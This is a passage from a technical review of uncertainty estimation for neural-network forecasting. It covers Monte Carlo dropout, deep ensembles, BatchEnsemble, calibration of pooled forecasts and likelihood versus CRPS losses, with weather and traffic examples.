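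The weights adapt to the dropout rate to some extent. When Gal and Ghahramani trained networks at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on atmospheric CO₂ data, the spreads of their predictions differed at the start of training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. They tested one type of network on about 200 data points, so this is weak evidence that the choice of rate hardly matters in general.

### Is it a posterior?

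Osband (2016), in *Risk versus uncertainty in deep learning*, objected that with a fixed dropout rate, the dropout distribution does not concentrate as data accumulate, whereas a posterior should. This happens in the linear unit because doubling the dataset doubles both the loss from error in the mean and the loss from variation between masks, so the balance between them hardly changes.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) point out that when each of $P$ weights can be on or off, dropout puts all its probability on $2^P$ separate points. Each point is the same set of fitted weights with a different subset set to zero. In a regression with ten weights, they listed all 1,024 resulting functions and found that none was the true one, so the true model had probability zero. The distribution also had many peaks regardless of the data, even when the exact posterior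 had only one.

The zero probability is less serious for forecasting than it sounds, because any finite set of networks gives the exact true weights probability zero, and a forecast with a noise term still assigns positive density to every outcome. A more serious problem is that the data never influence the masks. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) notes that the user sets the dropout rate and the noise level, and the variational fit does not adjust them. Le Folgoc and colleagues add that users usually pick the rate that gives the best accuracy. They suggest interpreting dropout as a different Bayesian model, whose prior favours switching weights off and whose masks are drawn from that prior and never updated.

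The main reply has been to learn the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect. A network that should become more certain can do so only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore treat the rate of each layer as something to optimise. For a layer with $K$ units, the KL term becomes, up to a constant factor,

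$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2-K\,\mathcal H(p),\qquad \mathcal H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, so this term pushes the dropout rate up, more strongly in wide layers. The training objective divides the term by $N$, so with more data the fit to the observations has more weight, which pushes the rate towards zero.

An on/off mask has no useful derivative with respect to $p$, so gradient descent cannot adjust the rate directly. Concrete dropout replaces the switch with a smooth version,

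$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac1t\Big(\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big)\right)$$

where $u$ is a uniform random number and $t$ is a small constant. The value of $\tilde z$ is usually close to 0 or 1, and it is closer to 1, meaning "switch this unit off", with probability $p$.

Gal and colleagues tested this on points from the line $y=2x+8$ with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, the scatter between passes shrank, and the estimated noise approached the correct value of 1. These changes partly answer the objection because they are in the right direction. However, the rates seem to respond slowly, roughly halving with a thousand times more data, and Gal and colleagues had no exact posterior to compare the scatter with. Each layer also uses the same learned rate for every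 input, so the rate cannot by itself make the network less certain about unfamiliar weather than about familiar weather.

### Gaps in the training data

Epistemic uncertainty should grow where the training data are sparse. In the CO₂ experiment, Gal and Ghahramani used networks to extrapolate beyond the record. The spread of their predictions grew with distance from the data for networks with ReLU units, whose output rises without limit, but stayed bounded for networks with TanH units, whose output levels off.

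More recent tests are less favourable. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a wavy one-dimensional function to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, leaving a gap in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, whose weights they sampled directly from the posterior, both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network had nearly the same spread everywhere. The result was the same in a two-dimensional test with a hole in the data, where the dropout network made large errors inside the hole but its estimated uncertainty did not increase.

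These dropout networks also used ReLU units, so the two papers may seem to conflict, but the linear unit suggests a way to reconcile them. Dropout variance scales with the square of the contributions. Far outside the data, ReLU outputs keep growing, and the spread grows with them. In a gap between two groups of observations, the outputs are of ordinary size, so the spread is too. If that is right, large activations caused the widening in the CO₂ plots, and the lack of data only coincided with it. The dropout spread of a river model trained on small and large floods, but no medium ones, would then give little warning for medium floods.

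Djupskås and colleagues used small networks on toy problems, and they say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. They also found that pooling dropout networks trained from different random starts was a partial remedy. The combined spread widened in the gaps, but this approach requires training several networks.

### Why the spread is often too small

Missing outcome noise is the simplest cause, but the scatter between passes also tends to be small for reasons that lie in the training. If the loss is squared error, its average over masks is

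$$\mathbb E(y-\hat y)^2=(y-\mathbb E\hat y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)$$

The loss therefore penalises disagreement between masks, and training reduces it. The penalty for scatter is 111 for the linear unit with ten large contributions and 1.1 for the one with 1,000 small contributions, so gradient descent favours the second. This loss does not reward a spread that matches the size of the errors, but the CRPS does, because it includes a credit for spread.

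The members also share their parameters. At a rate of 0.1, two masks have 81% of the units switched on in common, and all the weights come from one training run, so the members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the unmasked linear unit typically misses by 10, and the masks add independent scatter with a standard deviation of 3.3. The correlation between the errors of two members is then

$$r=\frac{100}{100+11.1}=0.90$$

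and the spread–skill ratio is 0.33. More passes do not help, because they only measure the same 3.3 more precisely. The example is close to the correlation of 0.86 implied by the early weather results of Garg and colleagues.

Raising the dropout rate increases the scatter of the forecasts for given weights. But it also removes more of the network in every pass, and at some point the forecasts get worse.

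### Masks in a rollout

A network that outputs all future steps at once needs one dropout mask per ensemble member. In a rollout, the modeller must either keep the same mask for the whole trajectory or draw a new one at every step.

Holding the dropout mask fixed across time steps fits the Bayesian reading better. The right weights are unknown, but they do not change from one hour to the next, so each ensemble member should be the same model throughout the forecast. Redrawing the mask at each step treats the model's error as new noise every time. Besher and colleagues describe the equivalent of a fixed mask for recurrent networks, called variational dropout, which applies one mask to all time steps of a sequence.

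Holding one dropout mask fixed throughout a forecast can give a much larger spread than redrawing the mask at each step. Suppose each mask shifts a one-step temperature forecast by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the shifts add up. After 40 steps, a fixed mask gives a spread of 0.1 × 40 = 4 degrees. With redrawn masks, most of the shifts cancel, and the spread is only 0.1 × √40, or about 0.6 degrees. Real weather models amplify some errors and damp others, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

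Keeping the same dropout mask across forecast steps makes sense if the main worry is a persistent bias, such as slightly too much warming at every step. Errors from small-scale processes missing from the input, such as individual thunderstorms, are closer to new random noise at each step. Redrawing the mask at each step also adds noise that varies, but there is no particular reason for it to match the size or pattern of the errors that thunderstorms cause.

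Adding the outcome noise variance $1/\tau$ only at the end of a rollout ignores how noise at hour 6 affects the weather at day 5. Including that effect requires adding a random draw to each member's state before the next step. Drawing that noise independently for every grid cell would produce speckled maps that do not look like weather.

### An early weather ensemble

*A generative adversarial network approach to (ensemble) weather prediction* (Bihlo, 2020) is an early example of Monte Carlo dropout applied to weather maps. Bihlo trained three separate networks to predict the 500 hPa geopotential height, the temperature near the ground and the rainfall over Europe. In a single pass, each network forecast the next 24 hours as eight three-hourly maps. The training data were four years of reanalysis (past weather reconstructed from observations and a physical model), and the test year was 2019.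 Dropout at a rate of 20% was the only source of randomness, and 100 passes made up the ensemble.

Every ensemble member started from the same initial state. Conventional ensemble forecasts vary the initial state because nobody knows the current weather exactly, and small differences grow. Bihlo recognised that without this variation the spread was unlikely to be the right size, and drew the uncertainty bands ten standard deviations either side of the mean, having found by experiment that this factor made them contain most of the test cases. If the bands were roughly 95% intervals, which for a normal distribution extend 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, the raw spread was about five times too small.

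The pattern of the spread was more sensible than its size. The spread was high around the remains of Hurricane Lorenzo as they approached Ireland, and along the western edge of the map, where weather entered from outside the domain. On a day of thunderstorms over central Europe, it was larger in Milan than in Lisbon. These are case studies, and Bihlo did not report coverage or a spread–skill ratio, so they show at most that dropout spread can rank situations by difficulty. The rainfall forecasts had little skill beyond nine hours. Much stronger weather ensembles have since replaced systems of this kind.

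### DeepSTUQ: adding a variance output

*Uncertainty Quantification for Traffic Forecasting* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows more clearly what dropout contributes, because it measures coverage with and without the noise term on the same base network. Its method, DeepSTUQ, uses a graph recurrent network that learns the links between sensors from the data. Two output layers give the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ at each sensor and time, so the predicted noise can be larger in the rush hour than at night, which a single $\tau$ does not allow.

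Training has three stages. The network first trains for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with dropout, at rates of 0.05 or 0.1 in the graph layers and 0.2 before the output. Leaving out the weight decay, the loss for one outcome $y$ is

$$0.1\left(\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)+0.9\,|y-\mu|$$

The first bracket comes from the normal likelihood. It penalises a small $\sigma$ when the error is large, and a large $\sigma$ when the error is small. The absolute error is there to speed up training and keep it stable.

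The second stage trains the network for another 20 epochs with a learning rate that repeatedly jumps up and falls again, so that the weights move between different good solutions. DeepSTUQ averages ten of these solutions into one set of weights. Qian and colleagues present this as an approximation to a deep ensemble that takes little computation. But averaging produces a single network, so any disagreement between the ten solutions is lost, and dropout remains the only source of variation between passes. The last stage rescales the variance output with one factor fitted to validation data, a correction known as temperature scaling.

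The tests used traffic counts taken every five minutes from four sensor networks in California, PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08, each with 170 to 883 sensors. Every model received one hour of data and predicted the next hour, and the models with dropout used ten passes. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals, with their average width in vehicles in brackets.

| Dataset | Sensors | Dropout only | Variance output only | Both | DeepSTUQ |
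|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 358 | 43.9% (20) | 92.1% (74) | 93.6% (73) | 94.8% (77) |
| PEMS04 | 307 | 34.2% (17) | 93.1% (103) | 95.2% (108) | 95.2% (105) |
| PEMS07 | 883 | 53.7% (31) | 93.9% (113) | 95.8% (112) | 95.7% (112) |
| PEMS08 | 170 | 49.9% (24) | 94.8% (93) | 95.9% (91) | 95.7% (90) |

Intervals from dropout alone covered between a third and just over half of the outcomes. They had no noise term, so their coverage mainly reflects how much of the uncertainty in traffic counts is noise. Judging by the squared interval widths, variation between dropout passes makes up only about 3% to 8% of the total variance.

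Combining dropout with the variance output still improved coverage on all four datasets, and on three of them the intervals became slightly narrower. The better coverage on those three therefore probably came from more accurate mean predictions, since the average absolute error fell by 3% to 5%. In this application, dropout seems to have been more useful for accuracy than for measuring uncertainty.

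Qian and colleagues removed parts of the method in an ablation, and the results suggest that the later stages add little. Weight averaging lowered the mean absolute error by 1% on PEMS03 and by less on the other datasets, with almost no change on PEMS07. Rescaling changed coverage by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement over plain dropout therefore comes from the variance output. In tests with 1 to 15 passes, the first ten gave most of the benefit.

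Good average coverage also hid a decline at longer lead times, as Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in the journal version, *Towards A Unified Understanding of Uncertainty Quantification in Traffic Flow Forecasting*. They replaced the single factor with a separate correction for each of the 12 steps and updated these corrections as new data arrived. Overall coverage was then between 95.0% and 95.4% on all four datasets, with narrower intervals than before on three of them. Each sensor and time is still assessed separately, so these figures do not measure the correlation between errors.

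## Deep ensembles

The members of a dropout ensemble share one set of trained weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A deep ensemble trains each member separately, which takes several times as much computation but lets the members differ more. Researchers had averaged neural networks for decades to improve accuracy before *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) turned the idea into a method for estimating uncertainty, which most later work builds on.

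### The recipe

1. Give the network a distributional output, such as the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a normal distribution, and use a proper scoring rule as the training loss.
2. Make $M$ copies with different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on all the training data, shuffled into a different order.
4. Average the $M$ predictive distributions with equal weights.

For a normal distribution, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which DeepSTUQ combined with the absolute error.

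The pooled forecast is a mixture, which can be sampled by picking a network at random and then drawing from its distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance, because its quantiles are easier to compute. Its mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the networks' means $\mu_m$, and its variance $\sigma_*^2$ is the sum of the within-network and between-network variance. For the three networks that predicted 50, 54 and 58 km/h with a noise standard deviation of 4 km/h, that sum was 26.7.

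The recommended number of networks is five. In the largest of the original tests, on photographs, five networks improved log-likelihood by 88% as much as ten did. The method also included optional adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs chosen to increase the loss, but this made no significant difference in the regression tests.

### Why each network needs a noise term

A common shortcut is to train several networks on squared error and use the variance of their forecasts as the measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks on a dataset of songs and their release years, and the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes. If the errors were roughly normal, the intervals were about a fifth as wide as they should have been, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96 between the networks' errors.

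The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on four other small datasets, where lower is better.

| Dataset | 5 networks, squared error | 10 networks, squared error | 1 network with variance output | 5 networks with variance output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

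On the first three datasets, one network with a variance output did far better than ten networks without one. The naval data are an exception, probably because the outcomes contain almost no noise, which squared-error networks don't model. Chance also accounts for part of the squared-error ensembles' penalty. A standard deviation estimated from five networks has a sampling error of about 35%, and when the five predictions happen to be close together but wrong, the log-likelihood penalises them severely.

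Using five networks with variance outputs instead of one helped much less. On the Boston data, the score improved by 0.14, which is less than the uncertainty reported for either the single network or the ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani's dropout network, with its tuned noise term, had already reached 2.46.

The variance output can also make the mean forecast worse. On the energy data, the typical error was 2.09 with it and 1.61 without it. The likelihood loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so a network can reduce the loss on a difficult case by predicting a large variance instead of improving its forecast.

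### Where the disagreement comes from

The networks in a deep ensemble give different forecasts because a neural network's loss has many low points, and the random initial weights and the order of the data determine which one training reaches. Linear regression normally has a single best solution, so five copies would all give the same forecast. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random initial weights and random data order were enough for good performance, and that training each network on a bootstrap sample made the results worse. A bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement and contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, so each network learns from less data.

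Disagreement between the networks always makes their mean more accurate than a typical member. For any outcome $y$,

$$(y-\mu_*)^2=\frac1M\sum_m(y-\mu_m)^2-\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

If the actual speed is 60 km/h, the three networks have an average squared error of 46.7. Subtracting their disagreement of 10.7 leaves 36, which is the squared error of the pooled forecast of 54. This algebraic identity holds whatever made the networks disagree, so an ensemble's better accuracy is not evidence that its disagreement measures how much is unknown.

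### A Bayesian average or a larger model?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles are a form of approximate Bayesian inference. The quantity to approximate is the same average over the posterior as for MC dropout. For an outcome $y$ with inputs $x$, weights $w$ and training data $\mathcal D$, it is

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw$$

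Ordinary training approximates the posterior over a network's weights with a single setting. This works poorly for a large network, because many settings fit the data well but give different forecasts. A deep ensemble combines the forecasts from several of these settings. Wilson and Izmailov view the goal as a good estimate of the integral of the forecasts over the posterior, which does not require true posterior samples.

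Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the family is correct, and with enough data it concentrates its weight on the best one. A deep ensemble weights its members equally however much data there is. This can be an advantage when none of the networks is correct, as is usual in weather or traffic forecasting.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's networks provides information that a single network lacks. They studied image classifiers, mostly in ensembles of four or five. The networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, as the Bayesian view predicts. But each network was also less certain about the unfamiliar images. When familiar and unfamiliar images had the same average single-network uncertainty,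 the networks disagreed about them nearly equally. Exact Bayesian inference, in a case simple enough to compute, did show extra disagreement on unfamiliar data at the same level of average uncertainty.

They then compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network that had the same overall score. The ensemble's improvements over a single small network correlated with the larger network's across images, with a coefficient of 0.81. The ensemble therefore seems to have helped in much the same way as extra capacity.

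This evidence is fairly strong for image classifiers, but it does not transfer directly to forecasting. A classifier outputs probabilities, whereas a forecasting network trained on squared error outputs a single number, and making it larger does not add an estimate of uncertainty. A fair comparison would be between an ensemble and a larger single network that outputs a distribution and needs the same amount of computation. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model, since training one large network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

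### Too narrow or too wide

Without noise terms, an ensemble's intervals are usually too narrow because the networks share most of their errors, as in the song data.

An ensemble whose members include noise terms can also produce forecasts that are too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that this happens when different calibrated forecasts are pooled. A forecast's PIT value is the probability it assigned to an outcome no higher than the one observed. The pool's cumulative distribution is the average of the members' distributions, so its PIT value is the average of theirs. For a calibrated member, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. Averaging several such values gives a smaller variance unless they are always identical. The pool's PIT values therefore cluster around the middle, producing the hump-shaped histogram of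 an overdispersed forecast. Forecasters still use such pooling widely, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) repeats the warning for forecasts of when a weather event will occur.

A short calculation covers both failures. Over many forecasts, let $E$ be the average squared error of the individual networks, $S$ the average noise variance they state, and $V$ the average variance between their means. By the identity above, the pooled mean has a squared error of $E-V$. The pool states a variance of $S+V$. The difference is

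$$\text{stated}-\text{actual}=S-E+2V$$

The pool's variance is correct only when the individual networks' variances are too small by exactly $2V$. If the networks' variances are correct, then $S=E$ and the pool's variance is too large by $2V$. In an ensemble without noise terms, $S=0$, and the pool's variance is too small unless the disagreement $V$ is at least half of the individual squared error $E$.

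Suppose the figures for the three traffic networks, $S=16$ and $V=10.7$, are typical of many forecasts. The pool's variance of 26.7 is then correct if the individual networks have an average squared error of 37.3, which corresponds to a typical error of 6.1 km/h rather than the predicted 4 km/h. If each network's typical error is 4 km/h, as predicted, the pooled mean is typically off by only 2.3 km/h, and the pool's standard deviation of 5.2 km/h is more than twice that error.

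The excess is small when the networks nearly agree. If the members are calibrated and $V$ is 5% of $E$, the pool's standard deviation is about 5% too large. But the excess can still make an ensemble less well calibrated than one of its members. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on California house prices, every method overstated the uncertainty and a single network with a variance output was the best calibrated. Deep ensembles and MC dropout added between-model variance to intervals that were already too wide.

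### Calibrate the pool rather than its members

Calibrating every network before pooling can increase the ensemble's calibration error. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) demonstrated this in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes. They calibrated the networks with temperature scaling, which uses one fitted number to make all of a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme. Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between a classifier's stated confidence and its accuracy.

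| Forecast | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 70.8% | 9.8 |
| Pool of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9 |
| Individual networks after calibration | 70.8% | 2.1 |
| Pool of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 |
| Networks pooled first, then calibrated | 78.4% | 3.4 |

Pooling the networks' predictions raises accuracy and lowers confidence. This improves calibration when the individual networks are overconfident, but when they are already calibrated, the pooled prediction becomes seriously underconfident. Adding networks can therefore worsen calibration. In a test with 1,000 training images and a training method that tends to make networks underconfident, the calibration error rose from 7.3 for one network to 12.4 for four and 13.9 for fifteen.

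Calibrating the pool fixes this without losing the accuracy. Fitting one shared temperature to all the networks so that the pool is calibrated works about equally well, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms. The individual networks then end up slightly overconfident, as the variance calculation predicts. Both approaches need data held back from training. When Rahaman and Thiery fitted the temperature on the training set, calibration did not improve.

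These experiments used images, but the theorem covers any numerical outcome, and continuous forecasts have similar remedies. Gneiting and Ranjan discuss a pool, which meteorologists have used successfully, that adjusts the spread of each member's distribution before averaging. Another option is to reshape the averaged distribution with a beta distribution function, which can make it narrower or wider. An ordinary weighted average cannot correct the spread when every member's distribution is too wide, whatever the weights.

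### An ensemble for traffic speeds

Mallick, Balaprakash and Macfarlane (2022), in *Deep-Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting*, applied deep ensembles to data from 207 road sensors in Los Angeles County. They used the graph recurrent network DCRNN and changed two parts of the standard ensemble procedure.

The networks predict quantiles instead of a mean and variance, so the noise does not have to be normal. During training, each example comes with a random level $q$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to output the speed that the outcome will fall below with probability $q$. After training, the same network can predict any quantile.

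The members also differ in their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Mallick and colleagues built the ensemble in four steps:

1. An automated search trained and tested 453 configurations in 12 hours, with 100 training jobs running in parallel.
2. They fitted a Gaussian copula to the best 10%. A copula is a model of how several quantities vary together, so it can learn, for instance, that larger networks need a lower learning rate.
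3. They drew 100 new configurations from the copula and trained a network with each.
4. They kept the 25 networks with the lowest loss on validation data.

The last step mattered because the median loss of the 100 new networks was 2.47, about the same as the default configuration's 2.46. The table compares the ensemble with a single DCRNN trained for the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles. Widths and mean interval scores (MIS) are for 95% intervals, and all figures are in miles per hour.

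| Lead time | Ensemble: average error | Ensemble: width | Ensemble: MIS | Single network: average error | Single network: width | Single network: MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.21 | 8.3 | 24.8 | 2.43 | 12.4 | 18.3 |
| 30 minutes | 2.44 | 10.5 | 27.4 | 2.79 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| 60 minutes | 2.83 | 12.3 | 29.3 | 3.19 | 14.5 | 25.7 |

The ensemble's point forecasts were 9% to 13% more accurate, but its intervals scored worse at every lead time. Mallick and colleagues say their method had the best MIS except for a network trained directly on that score, but their table shows that the ordinary quantile network also beat the ensemble. The ensemble did better than a Bayesian method that sampled 25 sets of weights and had an MIS between 30 and 32.

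At the 95% level, MIS adds 40 points for each mile per hour by which an outcome misses the interval. At 15 minutes, outcomes therefore missed the ensemble's intervals by an average of 0.41 miles per hour, counting outcomes inside the interval as zero, compared with 0.15 for the single network. This suggests the ensemble's intervals were too narrow, although Mallick and colleagues did not measure coverage.

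Their formula for the noise may be part of the reason. It sets the standard deviation of each network's distribution to half the distance between the 33% and 66% quantiles. For a normal distribution, this is only about 0.43 standard deviations, so the formula captures less than a fifth of the noise variance. Using the 16% and 84% quantiles instead would give approximately the right value. If the intervals in the comparison relied on the 33% and 66% quantiles, they would be much too narrow.

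The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the single network's scores come from the earlier benchmark of Wu and colleagues, which did not use this hyperparameter search. Some of the ensemble's advantage in accuracy may therefore come from tuning.

Mallick and colleagues also estimated the two kinds of uncertainty separately for each sensor. Both the noise estimate and the disagreement between networks were larger where speeds varied more, so they recommend forecasting no more than 15 minutes ahead at the 11 most variable sensors. The advice seems sensible, but because both increased together, it is doubtful that disagreement measures only the uncertainty that more data could reduce. Abe and colleagues urge the same caution because they found that disagreement tracked the uncertainty of a single network on image data.

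### Ensembles in a rollout

In a multi-step forecast, each network should normally continue from its own earlier predictions, so that its errors accumulate as they do with a fixed dropout mask.

Differences between networks do not represent uncertainty about the current weather, so weather forecasters can also vary the initial state. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) combined 90 weather networks with six initial perturbations to make 540 members. Members that share a network also share its biases, so the 540 forecasts are not independent. If every network starts from the same six states, the ensemble also contains only six samples of the uncertainty in the initial state.

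As with dropout, outcome noise must also be added at every step, with realistic correlation between neighbouring cells. Training more networks does not provide that correlation.

### BatchEnsemble, a cheaper substitute

A deep ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the memory and training of one. BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces this by sharing most of the weights. Each layer has one weight matrix $W$ for all members. Member $k$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_k$ and $s_k$, which rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. Its weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is then

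$$W^{(k)}_{ij}=W_{ij}\,r_{k,i}\,s_{k,j}$$

Each member can also have its own bias vector $b_k$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so ten separate copies need ten million. A ten-member BatchEnsemble needs one million shared weights plus 3,000 parameters for each member, or 1.03 million in total. Training adjusts every member's vectors, whereas MC dropout samples its masks at random.

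Blørstad and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles, MC dropout and a single network, using ten members per ensemble. For time series, they built a recurrent version of BatchEnsemble and used two datasets, 397 months of US electricity production and 3,650 daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. Each network received 12 values and forecast the next five one at a time, feeding its own random draws back in as inputs.

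BatchEnsemble had the most accurate forecasts and the best log-likelihood on both the electricity and temperature series, with the deep ensemble close behind in accuracy. The calibration rankings differed between the two series. On the electricity series, BatchEnsemble came first on one measure and tied with the single network on another. On the temperature series, the deep ensemble was best calibrated and BatchEnsemble was a close second. MC dropout had the worst log-likelihood on the electricity series, but its calibration there was similar to the deep ensemble's.

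BatchEnsemble used 10,790 parameters for these forecasts, compared with 55,380 for the deep ensemble and 5,538 for a single network. Its extra vectors nearly doubled the single network's parameter count because that network is small. In a large network, they would increase the count by a much smaller percentage.

The house-price tests give another reason not to treat disagreement among ensemble members as a measurement of uncertainty. Blørstad and colleagues moved extreme cases from the training data to the test set. The deep ensemble predicted an average variance of 0.417, on data scaled to the range 0 to 1, while its mean squared error was only about 0.03. BatchEnsemble had about the same error and predicted an average variance of 0.111. Both methods overestimated the uncertainty, although a few extreme forecasts may dominate these averages.

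Two short series at single locations are weak evidence for spatiotemporal forecasting, and results on images differ. Zamyatin and colleagues (2026), as discussed by Blørstad and colleagues, found that BatchEnsemble clearly underperformed deep ensembles in image classification. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, keep the ensemble members too similar. They acknowledge that this does not explain why BatchEnsemble also did worse in a network without such filters. If the explanation is even partly right, BatchEnsemble may have the same problem in gridded weather and pollution forecasting, where many models use this kind of filter.

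## Networks that output a distribution at each location

In the dropout and ensemble results so far, most of the useful spread came from a noise term, which is a simple direct distributional output. A forecasting network can also use such an output without dropout or an ensemble. This requires changing only the last layer and the loss, and one forward pass then gives a distribution for every location and lead time. The types of output differ in which distribution shapes they can represent and in how training can fail.

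### A mean and a variance

The simplest layer outputs two numbers for each place and time, the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of a normal distribution. Many networks output $\log\sigma^2$, which keeps the variance positive. The usual loss for an outcome $y$ is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), without its constant:

$$L=\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The main alternative is the CRPS, which has a closed form for a normal distribution. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the standard normal distribution function and density, it is

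$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right]$$

Garg and colleagues trained their early weather networks for geopotential and temperature with this formula as the loss, a common approach in the statistical correction of weather forecasts. If the outcomes are normally distributed, both losses have the same best solution, though training does not always reach it.

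### How likelihood training excuses hard cases

The problem shows in the gradients of the likelihood loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The second gradient is zero when the variance equals the squared error, so training raises the variance until it matches the squared errors, whatever caused them. The first gradient divides each error by that variance, so cases that the network forecasts badly have little influence on its mean forecast.

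Suppose a traffic forecasting network is off by 2 km/h in an easy case and by 20 km/h in a hard one, and its predicted standard deviations match these errors. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the predicted mean under four losses.

| Loss | Easy case | Hard case | Hard relative to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Normal likelihood | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
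| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CRPS | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |

Training with the CRPS gives equal weight to cases that are hard and easy to predict, whereas squared error gives most weight to the hard ones and the likelihood gives most to the easy ones. This is because the CRPS gradient with respect to the predicted mean, $1-2\Phi(z)$, depends only on $z$, the error divided by the predicted standard deviation.

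*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) describes this as a "rich get richer" effect. A network usually fits some regions of the data first. Its predicted variance shrinks there, so those regions gain weight in training and the rest of the data matters less and less. On a sine curve with a little noise, a network trained with likelihood still fitted only part of the curve after ten million updates and covered the rest with a wide uncertainty band. With squared error, the network fitted the curve in about 100,000 updates.

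The likelihood gives less weight to noisy cases, which is sensible when the noise is real, but it does the same to patterns that the network has yet to learn. In a test on predicting how an object moves, Seitzer and colleagues found that the cases given less weight were the most important ones, because they involved physical interactions. Forecasts of the onset of a traffic jam could be poor for the same reason.

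Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$L_\beta=\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\,L$$

The brackets mean that the software treats the factor as a constant when it computes gradients. The gradient for the mean is then the error divided by $\sigma^{2-2\beta}$ instead of $\sigma^2$. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. For any β, the gradient for the variance is still zero where the variance equals the squared error, so the variance still estimates the squared error.

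Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5. On the small energy dataset where Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had earlier found that a variance output reduced accuracy, this setting lowered the typical error from 2.25 to 1.12, close to the 0.92 of a network trained on squared error. It also improved the log-likelihood from −3.22 to −2.41. On a simulated robot task, the error fell by 41%.

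For depth maps estimated from photographs, β-NLL with β = 0.5 made the predictions slightly more accurate but lowered the log-likelihood from −4.5 to −7.5. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, often gave better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate means. None of these tests involved weather or traffic forecasts, so the best β for such data is an open question.

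### Mixtures for quantities with two regimes

Traffic on a road can be flowing freely or jammed, with little in between. Suppose there is a 70% chance of free flow at about 90 km/h and a 30% chance of a jam at about 20 km/h, each with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a mean of 69 km/h and a standard deviation of 32 km/h. It gives a 33% probability to speeds between 40 and 70 km/h, which almost never occur, and its 90% interval runs from 16 to 122 km/h.

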